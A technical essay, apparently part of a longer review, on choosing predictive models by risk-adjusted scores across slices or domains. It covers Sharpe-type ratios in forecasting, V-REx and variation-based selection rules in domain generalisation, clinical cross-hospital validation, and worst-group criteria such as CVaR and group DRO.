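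Liu and Vicente consider it an advantage that nobody has to choose an artificial weight or threshold to settle how much accuracy to trade for fairness. I don't find this convincing, because the choice of reference loss settles that trade-off. They set it to 0.37, slightly below the highest training loss of 0.394. A higher value could have given an enormous ratio to an inaccurate model with almost no unfairness, while a lower one would have ruled out more of the fairer models. They suggest that the denominator could be any measure of how much results differ between subgroups, so a standard deviation across slices would qualify. They also mention versions from finance that divide by a measure of the worst outcomes, such as conditional value at risk.

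In SharpeRatio@k, the variability is across policies. A policy is a rule for acting, such as which product to show a customer, and off-policy evaluation estimates how well new policies would do from data logged under an old one. A team can use those estimates to discard poor candidates, test the best k on real users and keep the winner. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, treat those k policies as an investment portfolio. Their measure is

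SharpeRatio@k is the difference between the true value of the best of the k policies and the value of the old policy, divided by the standard deviation of the k true values.

The ratio rates the estimation method that picked the portfolio rather than the policies themselves. Its numerator uses a maximum instead of the ordinary Sharpe ratio's mean, because the team will keep only the best policy after the test. The ratio is never negative because the old policy counts as one of the candidates.

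*Risk-Return Assessments of OPE via SharpeRatio@k*, part of the documentation for the accompanying SCOPE-RL software, illustrates the metric's purpose with two estimators. They have the same mean squared error (11.3) and the same rank correlation with the truth (0.413), and both include the best policy in their top three. One underrates good policies, while the other overrates bad ones and would expose real users to them during the test. Only SharpeRatio@k distinguishes the two. In Acrobot, a simulated control task, an estimator called MIS looked the most accurate by conventional measures because it ranked nearly all the policies correctly, but it overrated one of the worst. When four or more policies were to be tested, SharpeRatio@k favoured two safer estimators.

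A second example compares a cautious estimator with one that ranks policies at random. The cautious estimator has the higher ratio when the old policy is worth 5, the two are equal at 10, and the random one is higher at 15. SCOPE-RL presents this as useful guidance that takes the existing policy into account. The same sensitivity to the reference level moved the choice from B to C to A. Here it makes sense because, if the existing policy is already good, only a risky choice is likely to find something better.

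Researchers in information retrieval, who compare search engines, have a problem much closer to choosing a model from slice scores. Each query acts as a slice, and a new ranking method can raise average quality while ruining the results for some queries. Their measure URisk starts from the difference between the new system and a baseline on each query and counts losses more heavily than gains:

URisk = mean difference − α × average shortfall.

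With B as the baseline, model A's mean lead is 6 points and its average shortfall is 2.4, so its URisk is 6 − 2.4α. Model C never falls below B, so its URisk is 4 whatever the value of α. The developer should choose C if α is above 0.83, which means that a point lost matters more than 1.83 times as much as a point gained. URisk uses the same two quantities as Omega, but it subtracts the shortfall, so a larger shortfall always lowers the score. This avoids the negative-ratio problem, but the user has to choose α explicitly.

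TRisk divides URisk by its standard error across queries to give a t-statistic. This helps show whether a difference could be noise, but it reintroduces the problem with negative values. GeoRisk removes the dependence on one baseline. It calculates each system's expected score on each query from the system's overall quality and the query's overall difficulty, then combines the system's average score with a risk term based on departures from those expected scores.

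### Forecasting gains as investment returns

The fullest attempt to use these ratios for comparing predictive models is Goulet Coulombe's study of forecasting, where the slices are mostly quarters. He defines a model's return in quarter t as

rₜ = benchmark's loss in quarter t − model's loss in quarter t,

where the loss can be squared error, absolute error or another standard measure. A positive return means that the model beat the benchmark that quarter. He then computes the ratios from the series of returns, with zero as the reference level. His Sharpe ratio divides by one less than the number of quarters when computing the standard deviation. Since the benchmark has its own loss in each quarter, it is an information ratio in the terms used above.

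The Sharpe ratio is related to the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists have used since 1995 to check whether one forecast is significantly better than another. The test statistic is in effect a risk-adjusted return, because it is the mean return divided by its estimated standard error. If returns in different quarters are uncorrelated, the statistic equals the Sharpe ratio multiplied by √T, where T is the number of quarters.

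Returns are usually correlated across quarters, because a model that misses a turning point tends to stay wrong for a while. The test accounts for this with a long-run variance, which adds the covariances between quarters to the ordinary variance. Goulet Coulombe argues that institutions should welcome the extra penalty, since a long run of bad forecasts is more likely to lead to a bad policy than the same errors scattered over a decade. He also notes that when a model's mean return is negative, the adjustment makes the statistic less negative. This standard statistical test therefore has the same defect as negative ratios, because it makes persistent failure look milder.

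His main application covers four US series: GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and housing starts. The benchmark predicts each series from its own last four values. The competing models include regressions, random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. Another competitor is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), the median forecast of dozens of human experts. The table shows results for GDP growth one quarter ahead from 2007 to 2019. An average return of 0.29 means the mean squared error was 29% below the benchmark's.

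| Forecast | Average return | Sharpe | Sortino | Omega | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.29 | 0.44 | 2.85 | 4.03 | 0.02 |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 2.22 | 0.10 |
| TabPFN | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.18 | 2.40 | 0.12 |
| SPF | 0.19 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 3.78 | 0.08 |
| Factor model | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The neural network, TabPFN and the SPF have almost the same average return, but the SPF is well ahead of the other two on every ratio from finance. Goulet Coulombe concludes that the professionals are hard to beat because they rarely fail badly, which is a fair reading of those three rows. However, kernel ridge regression beats the SPF on average return, Sortino and Omega. Only the Sharpe ratio favors the SPF, at 0.47 to 0.44.

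The link to the Diebold–Mariano test also shows how uncertain these differences are. If the 51 quarters were uncorrelated, the SPF's Sharpe ratio would give a test statistic of 3.4. The reported statistic, which uses the long-run variance to account for correlation between quarters, is 1.56. No forecast in the table has a higher one, so none beats the benchmark significantly at the usual 5% level, which requires a statistic of about 2.

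The choice of loss mattered about as much as the choice of ratio. When absolute error replaced squared error, ordinary ridge regression moved from joint fifth to first on average return and also had the highest Sharpe and Sortino ratios. Goulet Coulombe acknowledges that users who dread large errors could build that preference into the loss and then judge forecasts by their average loss. He takes the loss as given and asks how stable the gains are, arguing that forecasters seldom learn their users' loss functions.

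For unemployment, risk adjustment changed the ranking of models most in forecasts four quarters ahead. TabPFN had the highest average return (0.48) and the highest Sortino ratio (6.1). Behind it, a random forest and a neural network had similar average returns, 0.20 and 0.18, but Sortino ratios of 4.8 and 0.5. One quarter ahead, LGB+, a boosting method that combines trees with linear corrections, had the highest average return (0.55) and the highest Sortino ratio (7.7).

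The last column of the table is the Edge Ratio, a measure Goulet Coulombe devised. It compares a model with its best competitor in each quarter, then divides the sum of the margins by which the model wins by the sum of the margins by which it loses. Multiplying by the number of competitors makes the ratio about 1 for a model with no special advantage. The factor model, which summarises many economic series in a few common trends, has a slightly negative average return but an Edge Ratio of 0.85, because it occasionally predicts something that every other model misses. Kernel ridge regression is reliably good but almost never the best model in a quarter.

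The three hospital models differ just as sharply. Model A beats the better of its two rivals by 8 points on each of slices 2, 3 and 4, and trails by 2 points on slice 1 and 12 on slice 5. Its Edge Ratio is 2 × 24/14, or 3.4. C's is 0.17 and B's is zero, because B never has the highest score outright. The ratio helps someone who can run different models at different hospitals decide which ones to keep. It is a poor guide to choosing one model for every hospital, because it doesn't measure how a model compares with any fixed standard. Adding a fourth model could also change all three values.

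### Before and after the pandemic

Goulet Coulombe left out 2020 and reported separate results for the years after it, so his tables can be used to check whether a good ratio before the pandemic predicted good performance afterwards, although he did not design the study to test selection rules. For each of the four series and three forecast horizons, one can pick the forecast with the best value of each measure for 2007–2019 and look up its average return in the later period. That period runs from 2022 to early 2025 for GDP and unemployment, and starts in 2021 for the other two series.

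In four of the twelve cases, the same forecast has the highest average return, Sharpe ratio and Sortino ratio. In two more, forecasts tie for the highest average return. The table shows the remaining six, with later average returns in brackets. HNN is a neural network with separate parts for different drivers of inflation, and it is compared only on the inflation series.

| Series and quarters ahead | Highest average return | Highest Sharpe | Highest Sortino |
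|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 | Kernel ridge (−0.23) | SPF (−0.45) | Kernel ridge (−0.23) |
| GDP, 4 | TabPFN (0.71) | SPF (0.43) | SPF (0.43) |
| Unemployment, 1 | LGB+ (−0.94) | Random forest (−1.05) | LGB+ (−0.94) |
| Unemployment, 4 | TabPFN (0.40) | Random forest (−1.11) | TabPFN (0.40) |
| Inflation, 1 | SPF (−1.54) | HNN (0.07) | HNN (0.07) |
| Inflation, 2 | SPF (−0.67) | SPF (−0.67) | Random forest (−0.35) |

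The Sharpe ratio leads to a different choice than the average in five cases and a worse one in four of them, although its one success, on inflation, is large. The Sortino ratio leads to a different choice in three cases and a better one in two. I don't think these results show a general advantage for any of the three measures, because the later period has only 13 to 17 quarters, all from one unusual episode. Goulet Coulombe also calls the results for those years suggestive.

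These results count against the idea that a good ratio protects its user from a change of regime. The random forest had the best Sharpe ratio of any forecast of unemployment four quarters ahead. Afterwards, its mean squared error was more than twice the benchmark's, while the neural network, which had looked fragile, beat the benchmark by 33%. The SPF, which was known for rarely failing, had the worst average return of all eleven forecasts of inflation one quarter ahead.

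Goulet Coulombe describes HNN as the only model that kept a positive return on inflation after 2021, and its Sortino ratio of 2.0 had been the highest before the pandemic. This is the study's best evidence for choosing models by a ratio. However, kernel ridge regression also has a positive return in his table, and at 0.12 it is higher than HNN's 0.07. Kernel ridge regression's average return on inflation had been slightly negative before the pandemic, so neither the average nor any of the ratios would have led anyone to choose it.

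The later period also contains a real example of the negative-ratio defect. For GDP one quarter ahead, the average return was −0.14 for LGB+ and −0.31 for the neural network. Because the network's returns also varied far more, it has better Sharpe (−0.40 against −0.66), Sortino (−0.44 against −0.75) and Omega (0.50 against 0.41) ratios. Ranking the two models by any of these ratios would have favored the less accurate and less reliable one. Ratios are most likely to turn negative after a shift that makes every model worse, which is when users most need a ranking that works.

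### Ratios across many forecasting problems

The same measures can compare models across separate problems. This is closer to the case of several hospitals because the problems, like hospitals, have no natural order. The return on each problem is the percentage by which a model reduces the benchmark's error.

Goulet Coulombe first computes these ratios across 20 combinations of economic series, forecast horizon and period. HNN had the highest average improvement, 11.8%. BART, a tree-based method, averaged 10.6%, but its improvement varied less, so it had a higher Sharpe ratio (0.97 compared with 0.85). Their Sortino ratios were identical at 1.62. The 20 combinations provide less evidence than 20 independent problems would, because one of the two periods contains the other.

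When the models had to predict a whole probability distribution instead of a single number, HNN improved on the benchmark by 17.1% on average, while BART was 47.7% worse than the benchmark because of a few catastrophic failures. Those failures hurt BART's average so much that a user could have rejected it without computing a ratio.

The largest comparison uses the M4 competition, in which teams submitted forecasts for 100,000 time series. Goulet Coulombe analysed the 48,000 monthly series, using a simple seasonal forecast as the benchmark and measuring variability across series. For 15 methods, average improvements on the competition's scaled error measure ranged from 4.8% to 11.6%. Ranking the methods by Sharpe or Sortino ratio instead gave the same order, apart from ties caused by rounding. The competition's winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, also came first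 on both ratios.

He suggests that a method that does well on such varied series is unlikely to fail catastrophically on any of them. The explanation may also be arithmetic, since the standard deviations of the 15 methods all lie between 71 and 78 percentage points and dividing by them changes very little. Much of each method's standard deviation probably comes from differences between the series that affect every method alike. On the competition's other error measure, the standard deviations range from 42 to 59 and the ratio changes some rankings. The overall winner rises from fourth on average improvement to second on Sharpe ratio, though the method in first place stays the same.

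## The case for penalising differences between domains

A hospital group that ranks models by Sharpe ratio penalises uneven scores because unevenness is harmful in itself. Researchers in domain generalisation, who study how models trained on several domains perform on a new one, penalise uneven scores because they treat them as evidence that a model relies on something that will change again at the next hospital. If they are right, a developer should prefer stable models even where unevenness itself does no harm.

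The inference runs as follows:

1. A model predicts from cues in its input, such as the shape of cell nuclei or the colour of the stain.
2. Some cues have the same relation to the label in every domain, and others don't.
3. A model that relies on a cue whose relation to the label changes will usually score better in some domains than in others.
4. Cues that changed between the source domains will change again in the target domain, perhaps by more.
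5. Of two models with similar average scores, the one with more even scores will therefore probably do better on the target.

Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to cues, for instance because one hospital sees harder cases. And similar scores across domains are no evidence about a cue that never varied between them. If all five source hospitals use the same scanner, a model that depends on quirks of that scanner could score similarly at all five and still fail at a sixth that uses a different scanner. So step 4 holds only if the target differs from the source domains in the ways that they differ from each other.

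### Extrapolating beyond the known domains

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, built this assumption into a training method. They expect the target to shift in the same directions as the source domains, but possibly further. Their objective, V-REx, is the Variance Risk Extrapolation that Zhang and colleagues tested on clinical data. It minimises

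R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ + β × Var(R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ),

where Rₑ is the model's risk, or average loss, in domain e. With β = 0 this is ordinary training. As β grows, training concentrates on making the risks equal, even if that means raising the risk in the easiest domain.

The link to unseen domains is clearer in a companion objective, which minimises the worst weighted combination of the source risks. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so it covers any new mixture of the known domains. Krueger and colleagues also allow negative weights, down to a fixed limit. A negative weight on hospital 1 represents a hypothetical hospital that differs from hospital 1 more than the other source hospitals do.

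In Colored MNIST, weights of −7 and 8 on the two source domains reproduce the target's 10% match between colour and label (−7 × 90 + 8 × 80 = 10). With the same weights, the colour rule's predicted error on the target is 90% (−7 × 10 + 8 × 20 = 90). The shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in both sources, so its predicted error is 25% under any weights that sum to 1. The shape rule has the better worst case as soon as the weights can go beyond −0.5 and 1.5, so the developer doesn't need to guess −7 and 8. With error rates as the risks, V-REx selects the shape rule once β exceeds 80.

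In Krueger and colleagues' experiment on this dataset, V-REx reached 71.5% on the source domains and 68.7% on the target, while ordinary training reached 87.4% and 17.1%. V-REx was therefore about 16 points worse on the source domains but about 52 points better on the target. However, some of the results in that comparison came from settings tuned on the target data.

Krueger and colleagues also prove that a linear model with exactly equal squared-error risks across the source domains must have the true causal coefficients. The proof assumes that the inputs include every cause of the outcome and that the source domains include three different interventions on each input. A model with wrong coefficients can have equal risks under at most two of the three, because the interventions would have to solve a quadratic equation. With 20 inputs, the proof requires 60 interventions. Five hospitals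 provide far fewer, so equal risks across them at best suggest that the coefficients are causal.

### How the penalty has performed

V-REx's advantage over ordinary training disappeared when Krueger and colleagues tested it on four DomainBed datasets using validation data pooled from the source domains. V-REx scored 52.1% against 52.0% for ordinary training on Colored MNIST (averaged over the three hidden domains), 77.9% against 77.4% on VLCS, 85.8% against 85.7% on PACS, and 66.7% against 67.5% on Office-Home.

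The Colored MNIST result suggests that a penalty in training is not enough, because selecting on source accuracy then discards the models that ignore colour. Performance also depends heavily on the settings. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random settings on versions of the dataset in which the mix of inputs also changed. In the cases they highlight, V-REx beat chance with 2.0% to 23.7% of the settings, and Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) with none. Without target labels, a developer needs another way to find the settings that work.

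Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026 are broadly similar to earlier ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still starts from DomainBed's result. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists V-REx at 84.9% on PACS and 78.3% on VLCS, against 85.5% and 77.5% for ordinary training, but copies these figures from earlier papers. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports that V-REx beat the paper's own method on Colored MNIST under oracle selection, but with a much larger variance (4.6 against 0.9).

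Two newer results are more favourable, though neither shows higher accuracy on a new domain. *RMBRec* (2026), a recommender system that treats different kinds of user behaviour as domains, worked better with the V-REx penalty than with two others of the same type. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares checkpoints from the same run that have nearly equal source accuracy. On PACS, their target losses differed by 0.17 on average with V-REx and by 0.27 with ordinary training. V-REx also had fewer such checkpoints per run (5.6 against 7.4), which by itself tends to narrow the range.

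### Accuracy minus feature variation

If selecting on accuracy discards stable models, the obvious remedy is to add stability to the selection criterion. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measure stability inside the network. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, before its last layer (2,048 features in their experiments).

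The variation of a feature is the largest distance between its distributions in any two domains, measured among examples with the same label. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 90% of examples in one source domain and 80% in the other, so a feature that records colour has a variation of 0.1 over the two. Including the target raises it to 0.8. Because the comparison is within labels, a higher share of tumours at one hospital does not in itself add to the variation.

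A feature can also be stable because it is unrelated to the label. Ye and colleagues therefore define a feature's informativeness as the distance between its distributions for different labels, measured in the domain where they are closest.

The expansion function s then limits how much variation can grow outside the source domains. For every sufficiently informative feature,

variation over all domains ≤ s(variation over the source domains).

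The expansion function must increase, never fall below its input, and approach zero as its input does. For Colored MNIST it is s(x) = 8x. If colour matched the label perfectly in both sources and was reversed in the target, the source variation would be zero but the total variation would be 1, so no expansion function would exist. Ye and colleagues call such a problem unlearnable. Their condition formalises the assumption that whatever is stable across the sources will stay stable.

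To test whether real data meet this condition, they plotted about two million features from networks trained on Office-Home. Some uninformative features varied little across the source domains but a lot in other domains, so no expansion function fit until they removed features with an informativeness below 0.15. The plot required data from the target domain, so a developer could not run the same check before deployment.

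Ye and colleagues' main theorem bounds how much a model's worst-domain loss can rise when unseen domains are included. The increase is at most a constant times a power of s(V), where V is the largest source variation of any linear combination of the model's features. If the last layer is linear and the loss has a suitable form, the power is 1, so the bound is proportional to s(V). In the general case the power is α²/(α + d)², where d is the number of features and α is larger for smoother distributions with thinner tails. With d = 2,048 and α = 100, the power is about 0.002, and cutting s(V) by 99% would lower the bound by only 1%. Ye and colleagues also construct problems where the increase is at least a constant times s(V), so no better proof could remove the dependence on variation altogether.

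The selection algorithm is simpler than the theory:

1. For each candidate, estimate the variation of every feature over the source domains and average the results.
2. Measure the candidate's validation accuracy.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest value of accuracy − r × average variation.

The ideal weight r on variation depends on the unknown expansion function. Ye and colleagues set r to the standard deviation of accuracy divided by the standard deviation of variation, using only candidates within 10 points of the best accuracy, so that a difference of one standard deviation in either counts equally. This is a convention rather than an estimate of how much variation matters, and adding or removing candidates can change r and therefore which model is selected. Averaging variation over single features is also weaker than what the theorem requires. Two features can each keep the same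 distribution across domains while the correlation between them changes from positive to negative, and the average would not reflect that change.

For each hidden domain, they trained 200 models using ordinary training and four specialised methods. They then compared the selected model's accuracy on that domain with that of the model with the best validation score.

| Dataset | Selected by accuracy | Selected by accuracy and variation | Gain | Largest gain on one domain |
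|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.9 | 86.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 (art) |
| Office-Home | 67.1 | 68.1 | 1.0 | 3.9 (art) |
| VLCS | 75.7 | 76.3 | 0.6 | 2.2 (LabelMe) |

The new rule chose a more accurate model for nine of the twelve hidden domains, an equally accurate model for two, and a less accurate model for the other. If each of the ten differences were a coin toss, nine or more wins would happen about 1% of the time, but the twelve tests are not independent because they share training data. The size of the gain is less certain, because almost all of the gain on Office-Home comes from the art domain and the paper gives no error bars.

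The comparison may also overstate the rule's benefit. Selecting by accuracy from this mixed pool gave worse results than DomainBed had reported for ordinary training alone. On VLCS, ordinary training reached 77.4%, which is also higher than the rule's 76.3%. Part of the rule's gain may come from avoiding weak models that the specialised methods had added to the pool.

### Classification risk plus domain discrepancy

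In *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) propose a similar rule but justify it with a claimed trade-off. They define T(Δ) as the smallest discrepancy between source and target that any feature extractor can achieve while keeping the source risk at or below Δ. They prove that, for a fixed classifier, T is convex and never increases with Δ. They conclude that no model can minimise both risk and discrepancy.

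The theorem doesn't show that accepting a higher source risk lowers the discrepancy. Allowing a higher source risk only adds models to choose from, so the smallest achievable discrepancy cannot rise, but it can stay the same. For example, if the source and target distributions are identical, the discrepancy is zero for every model. A trade-off arises only when the features that predict best on the source domains also change between domains, as colour does in Colored MNIST.

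Their rule chooses the candidate with the lowest value of

0.8 × cross-entropy + 0.2 × discrepancy between source domains.

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. Discrepancy is measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the domains' average features after a mathematical transformation. For each hyperparameter setting, the rule considers only checkpoints between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss, which excludes the 5% with the lowest loss as well as the half with the highest. The theorem concerns discrepancy from the target, but the rule can measure only discrepancy among the sources, so it needs the same assumption as V-REx.

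Lyu and colleagues tested it with 12 specialised training methods. The means below are simple averages of the accuracies they report for these methods. For Colored MNIST, they used only the domain with reversed colours.

| Dataset | Methods for which the new rule did better | Mean, selected by accuracy | Mean, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
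| Colored MNIST | 9 of 12 | 10.2 | 11.4 |

Counting wins overstates the rule's benefit. On PACS, the rule won more often than it lost, but three of its losses were between 2.6 and 4.4 points, and mean accuracy fell. On Colored MNIST, mean accuracy rose only to 11.4%, barely above the 10% that colour alone gives, so the selected models still depended on colour. The best result there was with V-REx, where accuracy rose from 10.2% to 15.6%.

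### Hospitals and studies as held-out domains

Medical statisticians used a version of this approach before machine-learning researchers did. Their internal-external cross-validation is leave-one-domain-out cross-validation with hospitals or studies as the domains, but they examine the spread of the results as well as the average. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends this method over reserving one group of hospitals for testing, because it uses all the data and shows how much performance varies.

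Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, give an example where variation in performance between countries decides which model to choose. They predicted deaths among 7,435 women with breast cancer in eight countries and compared three ways of setting the baseline risk in a new country. They measured the C statistic, a version of AUROC, and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. They called performance good if the C statistic was at least 0.7 and the slope was between 0.9 and 1.1.

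| Source of the baseline risk | Mean C statistic | Mean slope | 95% prediction interval for the slope in a new country | Probability of good performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new country's own data | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Average of the other countries | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.41 to 1.58 | 0.22 |
| Nearest other country | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.15 to 1.78 | 0.15 |

The options have almost the same averages, but their probabilities differ by a factor of four. Snell and colleagues rank the options by that probability. With a single normally distributed measure and a minimum acceptable value, this ranking would match a ranking by Sharpe ratio with that minimum as the reference level. The best option, however, requires outcome data from the new country, which a developer may not have.

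de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data*, turned the practice into an explicit selection rule:

w × mean loss + (1 − w) × standard deviation of the loss between hospitals.

The rule depends only on the average when w = 1 and only on the spread when w = 0. With w = ½ it ranks models by mean loss plus one standard deviation. de Jong and colleagues estimate the standard deviation by meta-analysis, to try to separate real differences between hospitals from sampling error. The procedure starts from a basic model and tests each candidate predictor by internal-external cross-validation. It adds the one that lowers the criterion most, and stops when none lowers it.

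They applied six criteria of this kind to the diagnosis of deep vein thrombosis in 10,014 patients from 11 studies and obtained four different models. Equal weighting (w = ½) led to the same predictors as a criterion that ignored the average, so it is not necessarily a moderate setting. They acknowledge that the resulting model may be worse than a local one at some hospitals, and that no current method can reliably estimate the spread from fewer than ten.

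The result also depends on which measure the developer penalises. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* found no heterogeneity between hospitals in AUROC or calibration slope. But sampling error did not explain 83% of the variation between hospitals in whether the model predicted too many or too few bad outcomes overall. Most of that unexplained variation came from one hospital with few patients.

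*Developing and validating risk prediction models in an individual participant data meta-analysis* mentions excluding the hospitals or studies where the model does badly as another response to uneven performance. When Snell and colleagues left out one country with unusual mortality patterns, the probability of good performance with an average baseline rose from 0.22 to 0.32. However, the higher probability applies only to new countries that resemble the remaining seven.

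### A uniformly poor model is also stable

A classifier that guesses at random scores about 50% at every hospital, so a rule that rewards only stability would select it over any of the three example models. The theorem of Ye and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it limits the gap in performance between familiar and new domains, and a model that is equally bad everywhere has no gap.

Some measures of spread make the problem worse. In the abstracts of the 2018 MEMTAB symposium, De Jong, Moons and colleagues list the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) among their criteria for choosing predictors. If a developer computes it from error rates, a model that makes five more errors per hundred patients at every hospital gets a better score, because the mean rises while the standard deviation stays the same.

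Defenders of stability reply that they never use it alone. Their precautions are enough to exclude random guessing. Ye and colleagues combine stability with accuracy and estimate r only from reasonably accurate models. Lyu and colleagues discard the half of checkpoints with the highest loss. The probability that Snell and colleagues use is close to zero for a model that is consistently bad.

The arguments for penalising differences between domains don't settle the choice between models B and C, because they favour B even though C matches or beats it on every slice. Adding one standard deviation to the mean error gives 21.4 for B, 22.3 for C and 24.2 for A, so weighting the two terms equally selects B. The extrapolation argument gives the same order. If hospital weights can go as low as −0.1, the worst-case error is 23% for B and 25% for C.

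An advocate of V-REx would defend this result because C's 96% on slice 1 suggests that it uses something specific to that hospital, and a sixth hospital may be even less like the first than the other four are. But C may simply benefit from sharper images at hospital 1 and be no worse than B elsewhere, in which case choosing B gives up 14 points at hospital 1 for no gain. The five scores fit both explanations. Testing C on images from hospital 1 after blurring them or changing the stain colour would be more informative than any penalty computed from the scores.

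### Some domains are harder than others

Equal risk is the wrong aim if the best possible model would have unequal risks. Whatever cues a model uses, it will make more errors at a hospital that treats rarer tumours or has noisier labels. Krueger and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish errors that arise because the model has learned too little from errors caused by inherently noisy data, and that it may force the model to make equally bad predictions everywhere. In their simulations where noise differed between domains, V-REx performed poorly and IRM did well.

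The penalty can favour the less stable cue. Suppose a model that ignores its inputs has a loss of 0.5 at hospital 1 and 0.7 at hospital 2, where cases are harder. One cue lowers the loss by 0.2 at both hospitals, giving 0.3 and 0.5. Another lowers it by 0.1 at hospital 1 and 0.3 at hospital 2, giving 0.4 at both. The average loss is 0.4 either way, so a variance penalty favours the second cue, although it lowers the loss three times as much at hospital 2 as at hospital 1.

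In general, write the loss in each domain as d − g, where d is the loss without any cues and g is the improvement from using them. Then

Var(loss) = Var(d) − 2 Cov(d, g) + Var(g).

Var(d) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in a comparison, but the covariance remains and lowers the penalty on cues that help most where cases are hardest. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) derives the same term in a theory of how models begin to use a cue during training. In that theory, the first effect of V-REx depends on the covariance between the domains' baseline risks and the cue's usefulness. If the baseline risks are equal, this effect vanishes and the penalty works as intended, against cues whose usefulness varies between domains.

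The natural reply is to subtract the baseline before measuring the spread. In the example, the improvements are 0.2 and 0.2 for the first cue and 0.1 and 0.3 for the second, so the first now receives the smaller penalty. The information ratio uses an existing model's scores as the baseline, but a developer could also use the scores of a model trained separately at each hospital. Subtraction works only if the baseline does not share the candidate's weakness. If both rely on stain colour, both will do badly at the same hospitals, and subtraction will hide the problem.

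IRM avoids the difficulty differently, by requiring the same final classifier to be the best one in every domain rather than requiring equal risks. But it did worse than V-REx when Krueger and colleagues also changed the mix of inputs, and on DomainBed it was no better than ordinary training. Measuring feature variation within each label, as Ye and colleagues do, removes the effect of one hospital having more tumours than another. The effect of poor image quality is harder to remove, because blur changes the features as well as the accuracy.

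## The case for protecting the worst slices

Model A gets a third of its results wrong at hospital 5. Its 94% accuracy at hospital 1 raises its average but does nothing for patients at hospital 5. On this view, a developer should compare models by how they perform on their worst slices.

Criteria that penalise spread address this concern, but they also penalise a model for an unusually good slice, as happened to C with its 96%. A rule based on the worst slices ignores that score, so it can never rank B above C, which matches or beats B on every slice. Yang and colleagues note that when the groups are demographic, protecting the worst group is the same objective as minimax fairness, which measures a model by its performance on the group it serves worst.

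### Three ways to score the bottom

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest slice score. A low percentile leaves out a fixed share of the worst slices and takes the next score, so the 25th percentile of five slices is the second-lowest score. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the scores of the worst slices, which make up a fixed fraction of the total. With five slices, a fraction of 40% covers the two worst and 60% covers the three worst.

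| Model | Worst slice | 25th percentile | Mean of two worst | Mean of three worst | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 88 | 77 | 81.3 | 86 |
| B | 78 | 79 | 78.5 | 79 | 80 |
| C | 78 | 80 | 79 | 80 | 84 |

Ranking the models by their worst slice rules out A but leaves B and C tied, because it uses only one of each model's five scores. Averaging each model's two worst scores breaks the tie in C's favour.

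Selecting by the percentile favors model A, and would still do so if A's accuracy at hospital 5 fell to 10%. The percentile only limits how many slices can be bad, whereas CVaR also depends on how bad they are.

CVaR favors C when its fraction is set below one half and A when it is set above one half. No fraction puts B ahead of C. The fraction is easier to interpret than a reference level or a penalty weight because it is the share of the slices the developer wants to protect.

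### Training for the worst group and selecting for it

The same idea can guide training. Group DRO minimises the highest average loss of any group. During training, it gives more weight to the groups that currently have the highest loss, so every training example needs a group label.

Researchers usually test such methods on datasets with a misleading cue. Waterbirds consists of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, and blond men make up 0.9% of the training images.

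*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy by group. On Waterbirds, an ordinary network correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land but only 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Its overall accuracy was 97.3% with groups weighted by their share of the training data, and would be 85.4% with equal weights. On CelebA, it detected blond hair in 89.1% of blond women but only 47.2% of blond men. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but lowered overall accuracy by 3.8 and 2.7 points, respectively.

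The more informative experiment for model selection used three training methods that need no group labels. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss on the worst fraction of individual training examples. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples on which the biased network does poorly. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, collects the examples it misclassifies, and trains a second network with those examples repeated many times. Liu and colleagues tuned each method twice, once for average accuracy on validation data and once for worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, in percent.

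| Training method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Changing the selection criterion gained between 14 and 53 points. All three methods did worse when tuned on the average than ordinary training did when tuned on the worst group (72.6% and 47.2%). Tuning on the average typically led to weaker regularisation (less restraint on the size of the network's weights) and longer training. Both make it easier for a network to memorise rare training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones.

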